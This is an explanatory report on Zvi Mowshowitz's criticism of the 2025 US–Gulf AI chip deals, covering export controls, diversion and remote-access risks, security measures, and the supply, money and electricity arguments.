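# Zvi Mowshowitz's criticism of the May 2025 UAE and Saudi AI chip deals

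## What were the deals, and what did Mowshowitz say about them?

In May 2025 the United States reached preliminary agreements to let the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia buy advanced AI chips in far larger numbers than earlier American policy allowed. Most of the chips would come from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, and would go into new data centres in the Gulf. The Trump administration presented the agreements as a win over China, but many people who favour a hard line on China doubted that they were.

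Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, published two long essays that month attacking the public case for the deals. His own main worry about AI is that companies may soon build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) before anyone knows how to make it do what people want. If they do, he expects everyone to die, or at least humanity to lose control of its future.

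### The controls before May 2025

Training and running large AI models takes computing power, or compute, which depends mainly on the number and quality of the AI chips available. American companies design the best chips, and China cannot make enough of its own. Since 2022 the United States has therefore banned sales of advanced AI chips to China and other countries under an arms embargo. In 2023 it extended controls to the Middle East and Central Asia, partly out of concern about diversion, in which chips are moved to or used by a party the controls are meant to exclude.

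In its last days the Biden administration tried to replace this patchwork with one worldwide system, the AI diffusion rule of January 2025. *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) describes the rule's three groups of countries. A few close allies could buy chips almost freely. Arms-embargoed countries, including China and Russia, remained shut out. All other countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, were in a large middle group. Each of these could receive the equivalent of up to 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027, or double that if its government signed an agreement with Washington. (The H100 is an older Nvidia chip used as a common unit of measure.) Under separate limits, American cloud companies with trusted status could put at most 7 percent of their AI computing power in any one middle-group country, and at most a quarter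 of their AI chips in the whole group.

The caps were less strict for the Gulf than they look, because a company such as G42, an Abu Dhabi AI firm whose chairman is also the UAE's national security adviser, could apply for much higher limits of its own. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted when the rule came out that the company had to make verifiable commitments on physical and cyber security in return, and give assurances that it would not use the chips for purposes such as large-scale surveillance. Even companies that met the security standards could not build the very largest data centres in much of the world.

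The rule never took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, told its officials not to enforce it. The bureau gave two main reasons in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). The rule would have burdened American companies, and it would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". BIS promised a replacement but gave no timeline or indication of what it would contain, as the law firm Baker McKenzie noted in *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*.

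Even after the rule was withdrawn, earlier Biden-era rules still required government approval for Nvidia's chip sales to the Gulf. For a while the chips were not shipped, according to *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, an article in the law and policy journal Just Security. The May agreements are therefore best understood as a political promise that export licences would follow.

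### What each side promised

On the day of the withdrawal, Trump was in Saudi Arabia, starting a tour that also included Qatar and the UAE. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025), the kingdom committed to invest $600 billion in the United States, and a Saudi company, DataVolt, planned to invest $20 billion in American AI data centres and energy infrastructure. Many of the other terms concerned aircraft, gas turbines and a separate arms package of nearly $142 billion. The document does not mention chips for Saudi Arabia.

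Nvidia, the seller, announced that Humain, the Saudi state-backed AI company, would build data centres with a capacity of up to 500 megawatts and fill them with "several hundred thousand" of Nvidia's most advanced processors over five years. The first delivery would be 18,000 GB300s, from Nvidia's newest generation at the time.

The UAE announcement followed in Abu Dhabi on 15 May. According to the Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build a campus with five gigawatts of data centre capacity, starting with one, and operate it with several American companies. The department said the computing power was reserved for "US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers" (hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that American companies would run the data centres and that the agreement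 contained strong guarantees against diversion.

In return, the UAE promised money and some matching construction. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) adds the $200 billion to an earlier commitment of $1.4 trillion over ten years. As with the Saudi total, much of the $200 billion has little to do with AI, including $60 billion for oil and gas production and $14.5 billion for Boeing aircraft. The UAE also promised to invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States "at least as large and as powerful" as those in the UAE, and to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones.

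None of these government documents specifies the number of chips. The figure that dominated the debate, up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year for the UAE, circulated in press coverage, including *Trump Finalizes AI Export Deals with Gulf States* on the news aggregator Particle. Bloomberg reported that 80 percent would go to American companies and 20 percent to G42. Mowshowitz cites that split in his second essay, which was reprinted in ChinaTalk, Jordan Schneider's newsletter on China and technology. The split is a little hard to reconcile with the Commerce Department's statement about who could use the campus, unless G42 counted as an approved provider or its 20 percent was meant for somewhere else.

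The public did not get the text of the agreement, the actual security measures, or any account of who could cut off whose access in a dispute. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* raised the possibility that the administration had not yet settled crucial details, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) expected many specifics to stay private.

### How big is five gigawatts?

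Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI computing power whom Mowshowitz quotes, calculated that a five-gigawatt campus could support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips. He said the campus would be bigger than any other major AI infrastructure project announced up to then. His estimate allows 2 kilowatts per chip, which has to cover the chip's share of the servers, networking and cooling.

At 2 kilowatts each, 500,000 chips need about one gigawatt, the size of the campus's first phase. If the UAE bought its full allowance every year and installed all of it there, it would fill the campus in about five years. But Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, wrote in a *Statement* on the partnership (2025) that the plan was to start with 200 megawatts in 2026, enough for about 100,000 chips.

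By the same arithmetic, Humain's 500 megawatts could power about 250,000 chips, roughly the number Nvidia announced. The first 18,000 would use only about 36 megawatts.

Comparing 500,000 chips a year with the old cap of 50,000 over three years overstates the change, because American cloud companies had their own limits under the diffusion rule. A fairer comparison uses G42's share, which is a fifth of the total. G42 alone would receive 100,000 chips a year, as many as the rule allowed the whole country over three years with a government agreement in place. A B200 is also considerably more powerful than an H100. G42 might have won a higher limit by applying for one, but Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* still put its expected computing power at "vastly more" than the rule would have permitted. An unnamed administration official told the *New York Times* that the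 world's most powerful AI training facility in 2029 might be in the UAE rather than the United States.

### The two essays

The first essay, *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion* (Mowshowitz, 2025), appeared on 14 May, the day after the withdrawal and the day before the Abu Dhabi ceremony. It attacked the reasoning behind the new policy more than any particular deal, and accused the government of being "determined to lose the AI race" in the name of winning it. Its main target was David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, who had argued that America wins by spreading its technology quickly and building the largest circle of partners. Mowshowitz thought the race was instead to superintelligence, and that it mattered who held the compute when superintelligence arrived, not who had sold the most chips.

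Mowshowitz was not especially attached to the diffusion rule. He agreed that countries such as Poland and Portugal probably belonged among the close allies, and that a simpler rule might achieve the same thing. He insisted only that something with a similar effect replace it. He did not consider Saudi Arabia, Qatar or the UAE reliable enough allies to go without such a rule.

The second essay, *America Makes AI Chip Diffusion Deal with UAE and KSA* (2025), came out on 20 May, once the outline of the agreements with the UAE and the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia (KSA) was public. ChinaTalk reprinted it with bracketed comments by Schneider, which are often blunter than the essay itself. Mowshowitz began by conceding that the details might contain enough safeguards to make the deals better than the available alternatives, and that the agreements might even improve on the diffusion rule in the two countries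 they covered. But he thought the public defence of the deals made things look worse, especially Sacks's assurance that inspections could easily deal with diversion.

In both essays Mowshowitz argued mostly on the administration's terms. He set aside the danger of extinction and asked whether the policy made sense for someone whose only goal was to beat China. According to orthonormal, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, Mowshowitz thinks nobody should build superintelligence soon and sees that as a reason to control chips, but he was trying to persuade people who want America to build it first that they should want controls too.

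Not everyone who shares his fear accepts the first half of that. Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, argued that American mistakes may be welcome if they slow the leading AI companies down. He thought this could include selling chips abroad, since other countries would use them less effectively or for something other than advanced AI. Ruthenis acknowledged a solid counterargument, that a ban on dangerous AI research would be easier to enforce if the chips stayed in Western hands, but he would still have given up that advantage for a few more years. The essays are addressed to readers who want America to stay ahead, and someone who would prefer that nobody raced could accept every step of their argument and still not mind the deals.

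### The verdict

Mowshowitz called the agreements "at best" a second-best solution. He argued that the United States had made them necessary by failing to build enough power generation at home and by alienating closer allies over trade. Even if the deals made sense given those failures, he thought it would be better to correct the failures.

He then asked whether the deals were justified if one took the rest of American policy as fixed, assumed good faith, and cared only about the position relative to China. His answer was that they were if, and only if, all of the following held:

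1. Security is robust. The chips stay under American physical control, the United States decides what happens with the compute, and it keeps the leverage. It can also count on the UAE and Saudi Arabia to remain friends.
2. The terms were essentially the best that the United States could have obtained.
3. The deals make a major difference to how many advanced chips America or China can put to use. For most of these chips, that means that big American technology companies would have run out of money to buy them, or that there would have been no electricity to run them, or that China had spare advanced chips and nowhere to deploy them.
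4. The partnerships have more diplomatic effect, and the friendships are worth more, than he could see from public information.

The third condition rests on his assumption that the supply of top chips is more or less fixed and that American companies could afford all of it. If so, a chip sent to Abu Dhabi would usually have gone somewhere else, and a deal that only moves chips adds nothing to the American side.

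Requiring all four is strict, perhaps stricter than his question called for. The second condition seems to test how well the administration bargained. A deal that failed it could still be right to sign if it left the United States better off against China than no deal would. The first and third are harder to drop. Earlier in the same essay, responding to the economist Tyler Cowen, Mowshowitz gave a shorter list of necessary conditions: control over the compute, friends who stay friends at a reasonable price, and chips that America could not otherwise have bought and powered. That list does not include the best possible terms or hidden diplomatic value.

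Two days after the second essay, in his weekly round-up *AI #117*, Mowshowitz described the agreement as "anything from reasonable to civilizational suicide", depending on the security arrangements and how it was implemented.

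## Could the chips, or their computing power, end up serving China?

Mowshowitz's first condition was robust security. In the essay that ChinaTalk reprinted, he accepted that the data centres could be in the Gulf without the United States having to trust its hosts, as long as the hosts agreed to whatever checks were needed. The White House's casual way of talking about the problem alarmed him.

### What could go wrong

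China could gain from the Gulf data centres in three ways, and a safeguard against one may be useless against the others.

The most obvious route is physical diversion, or shipping the chips to China. A dishonest operator could remove them from a data centre, or a front company could reroute them before they arrive. Inspections and records of each chip's location help prevent this.

With remote access, the chips stay in Abu Dhabi and a Chinese company rents time on them over the internet, perhaps through a shell company registered elsewhere. Mowshowitz thought this far more likely than physical diversion. Inspecting the chips would not reveal it, so the defence is to verify who the customers are and monitor what they do with the machines. A disguised customer could also rent computers in an American data centre, but when G42 is the operator, an Emirati company does the checking, and American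 regulators have less direct power over it.

The last risk is theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. A company that runs its model in Abu Dhabi has to keep a copy of the weights there, and anyone who copies them has the model. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025) note in *AI Arrives In The Middle East*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that weights can cost billions of dollars to produce but take up only a few terabytes. They recommend ordinary cybersecurity, background checks on staff and surveillance of the building, along with hardware that isolates the weights from customers' software and limits how fast data can leave. With a limit of one megabyte a second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy out two terabytes, which gives the defenders time to notice.

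Mowshowitz was glad someone had raised the danger to model weights, and agreed that good precautions could reduce it. He was not sure anyone would take them, and he thought failure would be catastrophic.

### Counting server racks

Sacks agreed that keeping advanced chips from China was important, but said a security agreement and a "trust but verify" approach would easily achieve it. He argued that nobody can smuggle modern AI supercomputers like diamonds in a briefcase, because they are 8 feet tall and weigh two tons. To check on them, he said, "an auditor can just visit the data center and count server racks".

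Mowshowitz found it terrifying that people were citing this as a good argument for the deals. A rack count does not show what is inside the racks, so an operator could swap the chips for dummies. It also does not show who is using the chips, so it does not address remote access. He said he wanted to presume that Sacks had written without much thought and that officials were planning something far better. But he asked how anyone could trust the administration to take security seriously if its AI adviser did not.

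Sacks's statement did mention a security agreement, which could cover remote use. But his remark about counting racks was not a slip, since Patel and colleagues quote a second version from a Bloomberg article, in which he said that "all one would have to do" was send someone to count them.

Schneider doubted that the government could even count the chips. Kevin Wolf, a former senior BIS official, had told him in 2022 that the Commerce Department had only two people in China to carry out site inspections. Schneider wrote that the bureau's budget had barely changed since then, and that the administration had made cuts in its early days. He concluded that BIS could not do serious data centre inspections.

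The use of two inspectors in China is weak evidence about the Gulf. Inspectors in China had to cover many companies and needed the Chinese government's permission. Most of the Gulf chips would sit on a few very large campuses, whose owners want more chips and so have a strong reason to let inspectors in. A small team could probably count the racks there, but checking what is in them and auditing the customers would take many more people, with different skills.

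Schneider also worried about political pressure. He gave the government a generous 15 percent chance of solving the security problems once industry and politicians pushed back, and asked what would happen if an official tried to stop a shipment and a Gulf ruler called Trump. He thought the United States should at least have given American cloud companies an off-switch.

### An estimate from a chatbot

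Mowshowitz also asked o3, an OpenAI model, whether Sacks's statement was accurate, without naming Sacks. It rated the statement "mostly wrong". According to o3, a 20-kilogram carry-on bag full of H100 chips would be worth more than $1 million, and a thief could slide the chips out in minutes and leave cheap blanks behind. It estimated at most a 30 percent chance that a security agreement and occasional rack counts alone would keep advanced chips out of China for more than three years.

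He then asked how many chips would probably be diverted from a G42 data centre under such a regime. The model's 90 percent confidence interval was 5 to 50 percent. G42 was due to receive a fifth of the UAE's chips, and Mowshowitz generously assumed that no chips would physically leak from the American companies' four-fifths. The share of all UAE chips diverted would then be:

- at the low end, 20% × 5% = 1%
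- at the high end, 20% × 50% = 10%

If the UAE imported 500,000 chips a year and 1% to 10% were diverted, that would be 5,000 to 50,000 chips a year. Mowshowitz said some diversion should be tolerated because preventing all of it would cost too much, but he thought this much would be a big deal. He still considered remote access the bigger concern.

The estimate is not worth much as a forecast. It is a 2025 guess by one chatbot, o3, its high end is ten times its low end, and it rests on a security assumption that Mowshowitz himself hoped was false. It also has no time period, so applying it to each year's imports is a further guess. The chatbot also described remote access by restricted users as a "deemed export", but that term refers to releasing controlled technology to a foreign national, and in 2025 renting out computer time did not normally count.

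The reasoning also fits the hardware poorly. The price and the suitcase both come from the H100, which buyers can get as a single card, but Nvidia sells the GB300 mainly in racks of 72 chips that share liquid cooling and a fast internal network. Diverting 5,000 chips would mean moving about 70 racks, and 50,000 would mean nearly 700. A thief could instead remove individual trays, which a rack count would miss, but the buyer would need compatible equipment to run them.

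Electricity use would also reveal large thefts. By Heim's figures, 100,000 chips draw about 200 megawatts, and an auditor who read the meter would notice if half of that disappeared. So Sacks had a point about bulk, and theft from a working data centre is probably harder than o3's answer suggested, especially at the high end of o3's range.

But o3 also listed ways China could get the chips or use their computing power regardless of the machine's size. A front company can redirect a whole rack before anyone installs it, and a customer can rent a rack's computing power remotely.

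### What the defenders offered

Sriram Krishnan, who led the negotiations alongside Sacks, promised "rigorous security guarantees to stop diversion or unauthorized access". That promise covers remote use, which the rack count does not. Krishnan did not say what the guarantees were, and Mowshowitz replied that he hoped the administration was right but feared it was wrong.

Patel and colleagues argued more fully that the worry about physical diversion was overplayed, because American companies, or firms closely linked to them, would operate or use most of the computing power. They wrote that operations outside American hands would be "a tiny portion of the pie", an odd description given that they reported in the same article that G42 would keep 20 percent of the chips.

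They partly agree with Sacks about how to check on the chips. Software could report each chip's location to Nvidia, but someone with physical access to the chip can easily make it report a false one. They therefore wanted inspectors to turn up unannounced and count the servers. Unlike Sacks, they treat the count as one safeguard among many, each with gaps that the others should cover.

For remote access, they proposed strict know-your-customer rules that would require anyone renting more than a set amount of computing power to pass a background check. They admitted that such checks can fail. By their account, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made most of the silicon for Huawei's Ascend AI chips on orders from Sophgo, which they describe as a shell company. TSMC is sophisticated and has a lot to lose, yet it did not stop the orders. G42 also has a lot to lose, which is a good reason to doubt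 that it would knowingly ship thousands of chips to China, but a weaker reason to think that it would detect every disguised customer.

G42 described its controls to Semafor in October 2025, while it was still waiting for a new licence (*G42 leans on security in US chip talks*, 2025). It screens customers, workers and visitors, and does not let Chinese nationals work at the sites. It buys only Western hardware and keeps the computing systems physically separate from the cameras and cooling, so an intruder who breaks into one cannot easily reach the other. Monitoring software looks for unusual computing loads, which might show that a customer is training a very large model. These controls go well beyond counting racks, and some are aimed directly at remote access.

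Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador, had earlier promised regular audits under what he called a "Regulated Technology Environment", a set of security rules for any approved UAE organisation that acquires controlled American technology. In February 2026 G42 proposed replacing periodic audits with continuous cryptographic tracking of where its American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). In such schemes, a chip typically proves its identity with a secret key that a dummy chip would not have. If G42's version works as described, it would answer both of Mowshowitz's complaints about the rack count.

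It is less clear how much of this exists. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told Congress that month that G42 had agreed to build a "common operating picture" that would let American policymakers see whether anyone was misusing its UAE clusters. The National (2026) quotes him as calling the arrangement a voluntary pilot. Bloomberg's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reports that in April the State Department acknowledged that the Regulated Technology Environment was already operational, but said that G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" the common operating picture. These accounts all come from G42 or from governments that want the partnership to work, so an outside test of the controls would be much better evidence.

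### From licences to a standing exemption

At first the administration acted more cautiously than its rhetoric suggested. In October 2025, Semafor cited a Bloomberg report that the first approvals under the deal covered only American companies operating in the UAE and excluded G42.

In November, the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of "up to 35,000" GB300s. The wording could mean 35,000 each or in total, but Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, reported that it meant each. For G42, this was about a third of the 100,000 chips a year that its share of the May deal implied.

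The department made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and said that BIS would monitor compliance. It did not publish the requirements, and Hawkins reported in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain* that people familiar with the decision would not describe them. The government had reviewed the buyers and attached conditions, which formally addressed Mowshowitz's worry, but outsiders could not tell whether the conditions were adequate. In *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, a memo for the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, Soliman (2026) argued that codifying the standards would encourage emerging markets to choose American technology over Chinese.

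On 10 July 2026 the US government dropped the licence requirement for many buyers of advanced AI chips in the UAE (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). The exemption covers UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, as well as G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42. It also covers the American companies Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries. The rule does not cover Saudi Arabia, so Humain does not benefit.

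In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security justified easing the controls by citing the UAE's military partnership with the United States, including its support in the Iran war, and its commitment to preventing diversion.

The rule leaves some protections in place. Other companies in the UAE still need a licence, and the exemption applies only if every end user of the shipment is on the approved list, so G42 cannot simply pass chips on to an unapproved firm. BIS also enforces the licence requirement against companies with a Chinese parent wherever they are. Separate controls on dangerous uses and users still apply to everyone. BIS also keeps export control staff in the UAE.

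The government gave up the chance to review each sale in advance. Under a licence, BIS can refuse a shipment or attach conditions to it. The published rule sets no limit on how many chips G42 can buy, and no conditions on cybersecurity, monitoring or customer screening. The November conditions presumably still bind the chips that G42 bought under that licence, and the unpublished agreement between the governments may contain others. Schneider had worried that an official who tried to stop a shipment would meet political pressure. For approved buyers, the rule removes the review at which that official would normally have stepped in.

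The rule looks weakest on remote access. It covers exporting and transferring goods but has no specific provisions on who may rent computing time from an approved company. In *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, published in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, Mattone (2026) reported that critics feared G42's computing power could end up rented to Beijing. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary on the rule inaccurate. According to Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, his company's position is that the UAE's new status will make AI more secure.

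The exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. If the two have not become "U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to stay on the approved list. The rule does not define "U.S. companies".

TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* cites a Bloomberg report, published after the rule came out, that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Another option was to set up a new company in the United States. G42 had made no final decision and would not comment on the talks. American owners would make it easier for Washington to enforce its rules against the company, but the chips would still be in Abu Dhabi, and somebody would still have to check the customers.

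### Has anything leaked?

The official documents and press reports on the licences and the July rule mention no case of chips being diverted from the G42 or Humain sites. That counts a little in the deals' favour, but the record is short. G42 received its licence under the deal only in November 2025, and TNW reports that G42's chief executive was still describing what the first deliveries would power in January 2026. Remote access would also leave no missing hardware for a journalist or an inspector to find. G42 and the American government are best placed to detect it, but neither publishes its monitoring results.

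The most serious public allegation about G42 and China predates the deals. According to Middle East Eye, the *Financial Times* reported that American intelligence agencies learned in 2022 that G42 had provided Huawei with technology that China used to extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. If the report is right, sensitive technology once passed from G42 to China, though the report does not show that AI chips did. G42 says it cut its business ties with Chinese firms in November 2023. Helberg told Congress in February 2026 that, to the best of his knowledge after thorough checks, those ties were gone.

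## Was the United States better off selling these chips or keeping them?

Even if the Gulf data centres never helped China, selling the chips could still have been a bad trade for the United States, depending partly on what it is competing for.

Sacks and Krishnan wanted as much of the world as possible to use American technology. Krishnan said the deals would "help lock in the American tech stack in the region", meaning American chips, software and models. On this view, G42 filling its data centres with Nvidia chips is a win in itself. Mowshowitz cared about who would hold the compute when superintelligence arrived. In his first essay he asked what use a lead in chipmaking was if the only way to protect it was to give away its benefits.

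The disagreement is partly about timing. Mowshowitz conceded that if superintelligence is not coming soon, AI is a more ordinary technology and market share matters more. Even then, he thought, the United States would need to keep its lead in compute to get to the best products first. He added that Sacks himself expected AI to reach roughly human level within Trump's second term. If Sacks is right, he can't easily defend the deals as ordinary exports.

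Mowshowitz disclosed that he owns Nvidia shares. Selling more chips abroad would, if anything, raise the value of those shares, so he was arguing against his own financial interest. But he expected little effect, because Nvidia could already sell everything it made.

### Does buying the chips tie a customer to America?

Patel and colleagues saw Gulf money and electricity as benefits of the deals. They also expected the region to rely more on American hardware and software, and to commit to them before Huawei had chips to offer.

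Mowshowitz replied that buying American chips does not commit anyone to American models. Nvidia chips can run Chinese models, and a programmer can often switch a product from one model to another by changing a few lines of code. The Gulf states therefore had to use American models only to the extent that they had promised to, and the public did not know what they had promised.

Mowshowitz seems right about models, but chips are harder to replace. Much of the world's AI software relies on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving it to another company's chips takes work. According to Mowshowitz, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's CEO at the time of the deals, thought America would lose the race if someone built an alternative to CUDA or took Nvidia's market share. A commenter on the second essay worried that foreign buyers of Chinese hardware would help China achieve economies of scale.

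The best argument for selling is probably that each foreign customer Huawei gains would help pay for its next generation of chips and give programmers a reason to write software for them. If China ended up making good chips cheaply and in large numbers, America would lose its lead in compute as well as its market share. Even someone who shares Mowshowitz's priorities should worry about that, if superintelligence is far enough away for this to happen first.

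In 2025, though, China had few chips to sell. Mowshowitz argued that Chinese demand far exceeded supply, so any chip China exported would be one fewer for its own companies, and Americans should welcome that. Patel and colleagues agreed that Huawei lacked the capacity to sell its Ascend chips abroad. Schneider thought the Gulf's real alternative to American chips was no chips, and that the United States was offering at least ten times as many as Huawei could supply any time soon. The Commerce Department had also just warned that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world would violate American export controls.

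More recent evidence also suggests that China has few chips to spare. Cottier (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. One site does not show Huawei's total output, and China might still give up a few chips to win a friend. But the risk of losing the Gulf to Huawei seems to lie in later years, and the United States could have waited to see whether it grew.

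### The fixed-supply argument

Mowshowitz's case for keeping the chips goes roughly like this:

1. The industry can make only so many advanced chips in a year, and it is already making as many as it can.
2. Big American technology companies have enough money to buy all of them.
3. Those companies could find the electricity to run them.
4. So each chip that goes to the Gulf is one fewer in America.

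He acknowledged that Gulf money would matter a lot more if the first two premises were false, and that much of the question depended on what would otherwise have happened to the chips. If Nvidia ever had chips left over because of export controls, he wanted the US government to buy them and lend them to universities and startups.

A made-up example shows how the argument can fail. Suppose Nvidia makes 5 million chips in a year and the UAE buys 500,000. If America has the electricity to run all 5 million, it loses 500,000 working chips. If it can run only 4.5 million, it loses nothing, because the other 500,000 would have sat in a warehouse. If it can run 4.8 million, it loses 300,000, and the other 200,000 can be used in Abu Dhabi but could not have been used at home. The same reasoning applies if American buyers run out of money. How far the argument holds therefore depends on whether chips,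 money or power runs out first.

The first premise is also more plausible over one year than over five. Large, guaranteed orders from the Gulf could persuade chipmakers to build more factories, and then some of the Gulf's chips would be chips that would not otherwise have been made. Patel and colleagues went further and claimed that the deals would leave Western buyers with more chips.

Even if all the premises hold, American companies may still control chips that are exported. Under the reported split, they would get 400,000 of the UAE's 500,000 chips a year, and the United States would lose the use of only the 100,000 that go to G42. The American companies' chips would still be outside the United States, which matters because the host countries could cut their power.

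### Did American companies need the money?

Patel and colleagues thought the AI boom was getting hard to finance. The largest technology companies used to pay for data centres themselves, but the projects planned for 2025 and 2026 were so big that the companies had begun to rely on investment firms such as Apollo and Blackstone. More than 150 startups that rent out AI chips had weaker credit, and a single rise in interest rates could end one of their projects. The Gulf could offer both groups cheap financing.

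The same article slightly weakens this point. It says the biggest companies had the cash, but finance chiefs such as Microsoft's Amy Hood did not want to risk it on speculative projects.

Mowshowitz called the question "a major crux". He pointed out that these companies borrow at low interest rates and that a company like Elon Musk's xAI easily raised money for giant data centres. He also doubted the size of the Gulf's promises. The UAE had $38 billion of direct investment in the United States, and the $1.4 trillion it promised to invest there over ten years equalled nearly three quarters of the $1.9 trillion its wealth funds held. If the supply of chips or electricity limited how much data centre capacity could be built, Gulf money in American data centres would mostly replace other investors' money.

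Mowshowitz also argued, less convincingly, that American technology companies' shares should have jumped if the deals were so good for them. He rejected in advance the reply that investors had already priced the deals in. But Patel and colleagues wrote that the deals did not surprise them, and investors may have expected the deals too.

Events since then mostly support Mowshowitz on money. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) report in *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or 2 percent of the country's economic output. AI developers without those companies' profits are in a different position. Lee (2026) writes in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that Gulf funds have reportedly discussed joining a $20 billion to $30 billion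 funding round for OpenAI. That would help OpenAI, but the whole round is less than 5 percent of what the biggest companies are spending. Gulf funds can also buy shares in American companies without a data centre being built in Abu Dhabi, though they might be less eager to if Washington refused them chips.

Saudi Arabia is itself seeking outside money. *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), an article in the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah, reports that Humain plans to raise an initial $2.5 billion from local and foreign investors to build data centres in the kingdom.

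### Electricity

Mowshowitz took the electricity argument most seriously. Patel and colleagues said American grids were reaching their physical limits just as demand for AI took off, and that Europe, which might have helped, had too little power and slow permitting. The Gulf had cheap energy and could build quickly. Mowshowitz agreed that this was "clearly valuable".

Mowshowitz blamed the power shortage on American policy. The country had plenty of natural gas, he wrote, and the government could override permitting rules, set up special zones for computing and reform the nuclear regulator. Instead, Congress was moving to withdraw existing support for energy projects. He considered chips America's most strategic asset, except perhaps nuclear weapons, and thought it crazy to put them in the Gulf rather than build some power plants or ask a closer ally to do it. This was the main reason he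 called the deals second best.

Tyler Cowen agreed that it might be better to have the data centres on American soil, but he did not think it would happen, because local opponents would not let companies build fast enough. In that case, he argued, turning the Gulf down could mean that China got superintelligence first. Mowshowitz replied that local opposition was decisive only because America refused to make the effort to overcome it, and that he saw "zero evidence" of the government trying its hardest and failing. He also believed that China did not need the Gulf's electricity, because it already had enough for every chip it could make.

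Mowshowitz and Cowen were partly answering different questions, since Mowshowitz was describing what the government could do and Cowen what it would do. An official deciding whether to sign in May 2025 had no power to change American permitting law at the time, so Cowen's question was more relevant to that decision. Mowshowitz allowed for this in his four conditions, which take the rest of American policy as given, but he still wanted people to notice how much they were assuming.

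A commenter on the second essay noted that the campus needs 5 gigawatts, only about 1 percent of the roughly 440 gigawatts the United States generates on average. The commenter thought America could get that power by running existing plants more or exporting less natural gas. This is too optimistic, since a data centre needs a reliable connection at one particular place, including on the hottest afternoon of the year. But the campus would be a much larger burden for the UAE. According to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026), the full campus could use as much power as a quarter of the country's current demand. The UAE's advantage was evidently its greater willingness to build, rather than a huge surplus of electricity.

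In his first essay, Mowshowitz complained at length about American nuclear policy. ErickBall, a commenter on LessWrong, objected that almost no new American reactor would be ready in time if superintelligence was eight years away or less. In his second essay, Mowshowitz accepted that nuclear power might be too slow and relied on gas instead.

### What limited American building?

The best evidence supports Patel and colleagues' view that power is important, but not their view of how much the Gulf could help. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy modelled the finances of data centres in different countries and found that the time it takes to get a site running matters most. A one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, which is more than a doubling of its electricity price would cost. The United States and the UAE came top of their ranking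 because large projects moved fastest there. They also warn that grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition increasingly constrain projects in America, and that a one-year delay would drop the country to fifth.

Connecting data centres was not much faster in the UAE, though. Just Security reports that before the Iran war it took about 22 months to connect a 100-megawatt data centre there, compared with two years in the United States. So the Gulf mainly offered extra places to build.

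Companies have also turned to gas, much as Mowshowitz said they could. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas plants that would serve American data centres directly, about 35 times what the whole Abu Dhabi campus would need. Companies will probably never build some of these plants, but the plans suggest that fuel was not the obstacle.

Later evidence supports Cowen's point about local opposition. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* cites a March 2026 Gallup survey in which 71 percent of American adults opposed building AI data centres in their area. It also cites a Pew Research Center finding that the share who think data centres are mostly bad for the environment rose from 39 percent in January to 54 percent by the summer. In New York, the governor issued an executive order on very large data centres in July, and a tribe and an environmental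 group are fighting a 500-megawatt project in court, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Energy & data centers*. Days after the November midterm elections, OpenAI promised to change how it builds data centres, according to Combs (2026) in *OpenAI announces data centre community compact after political earthquake*.

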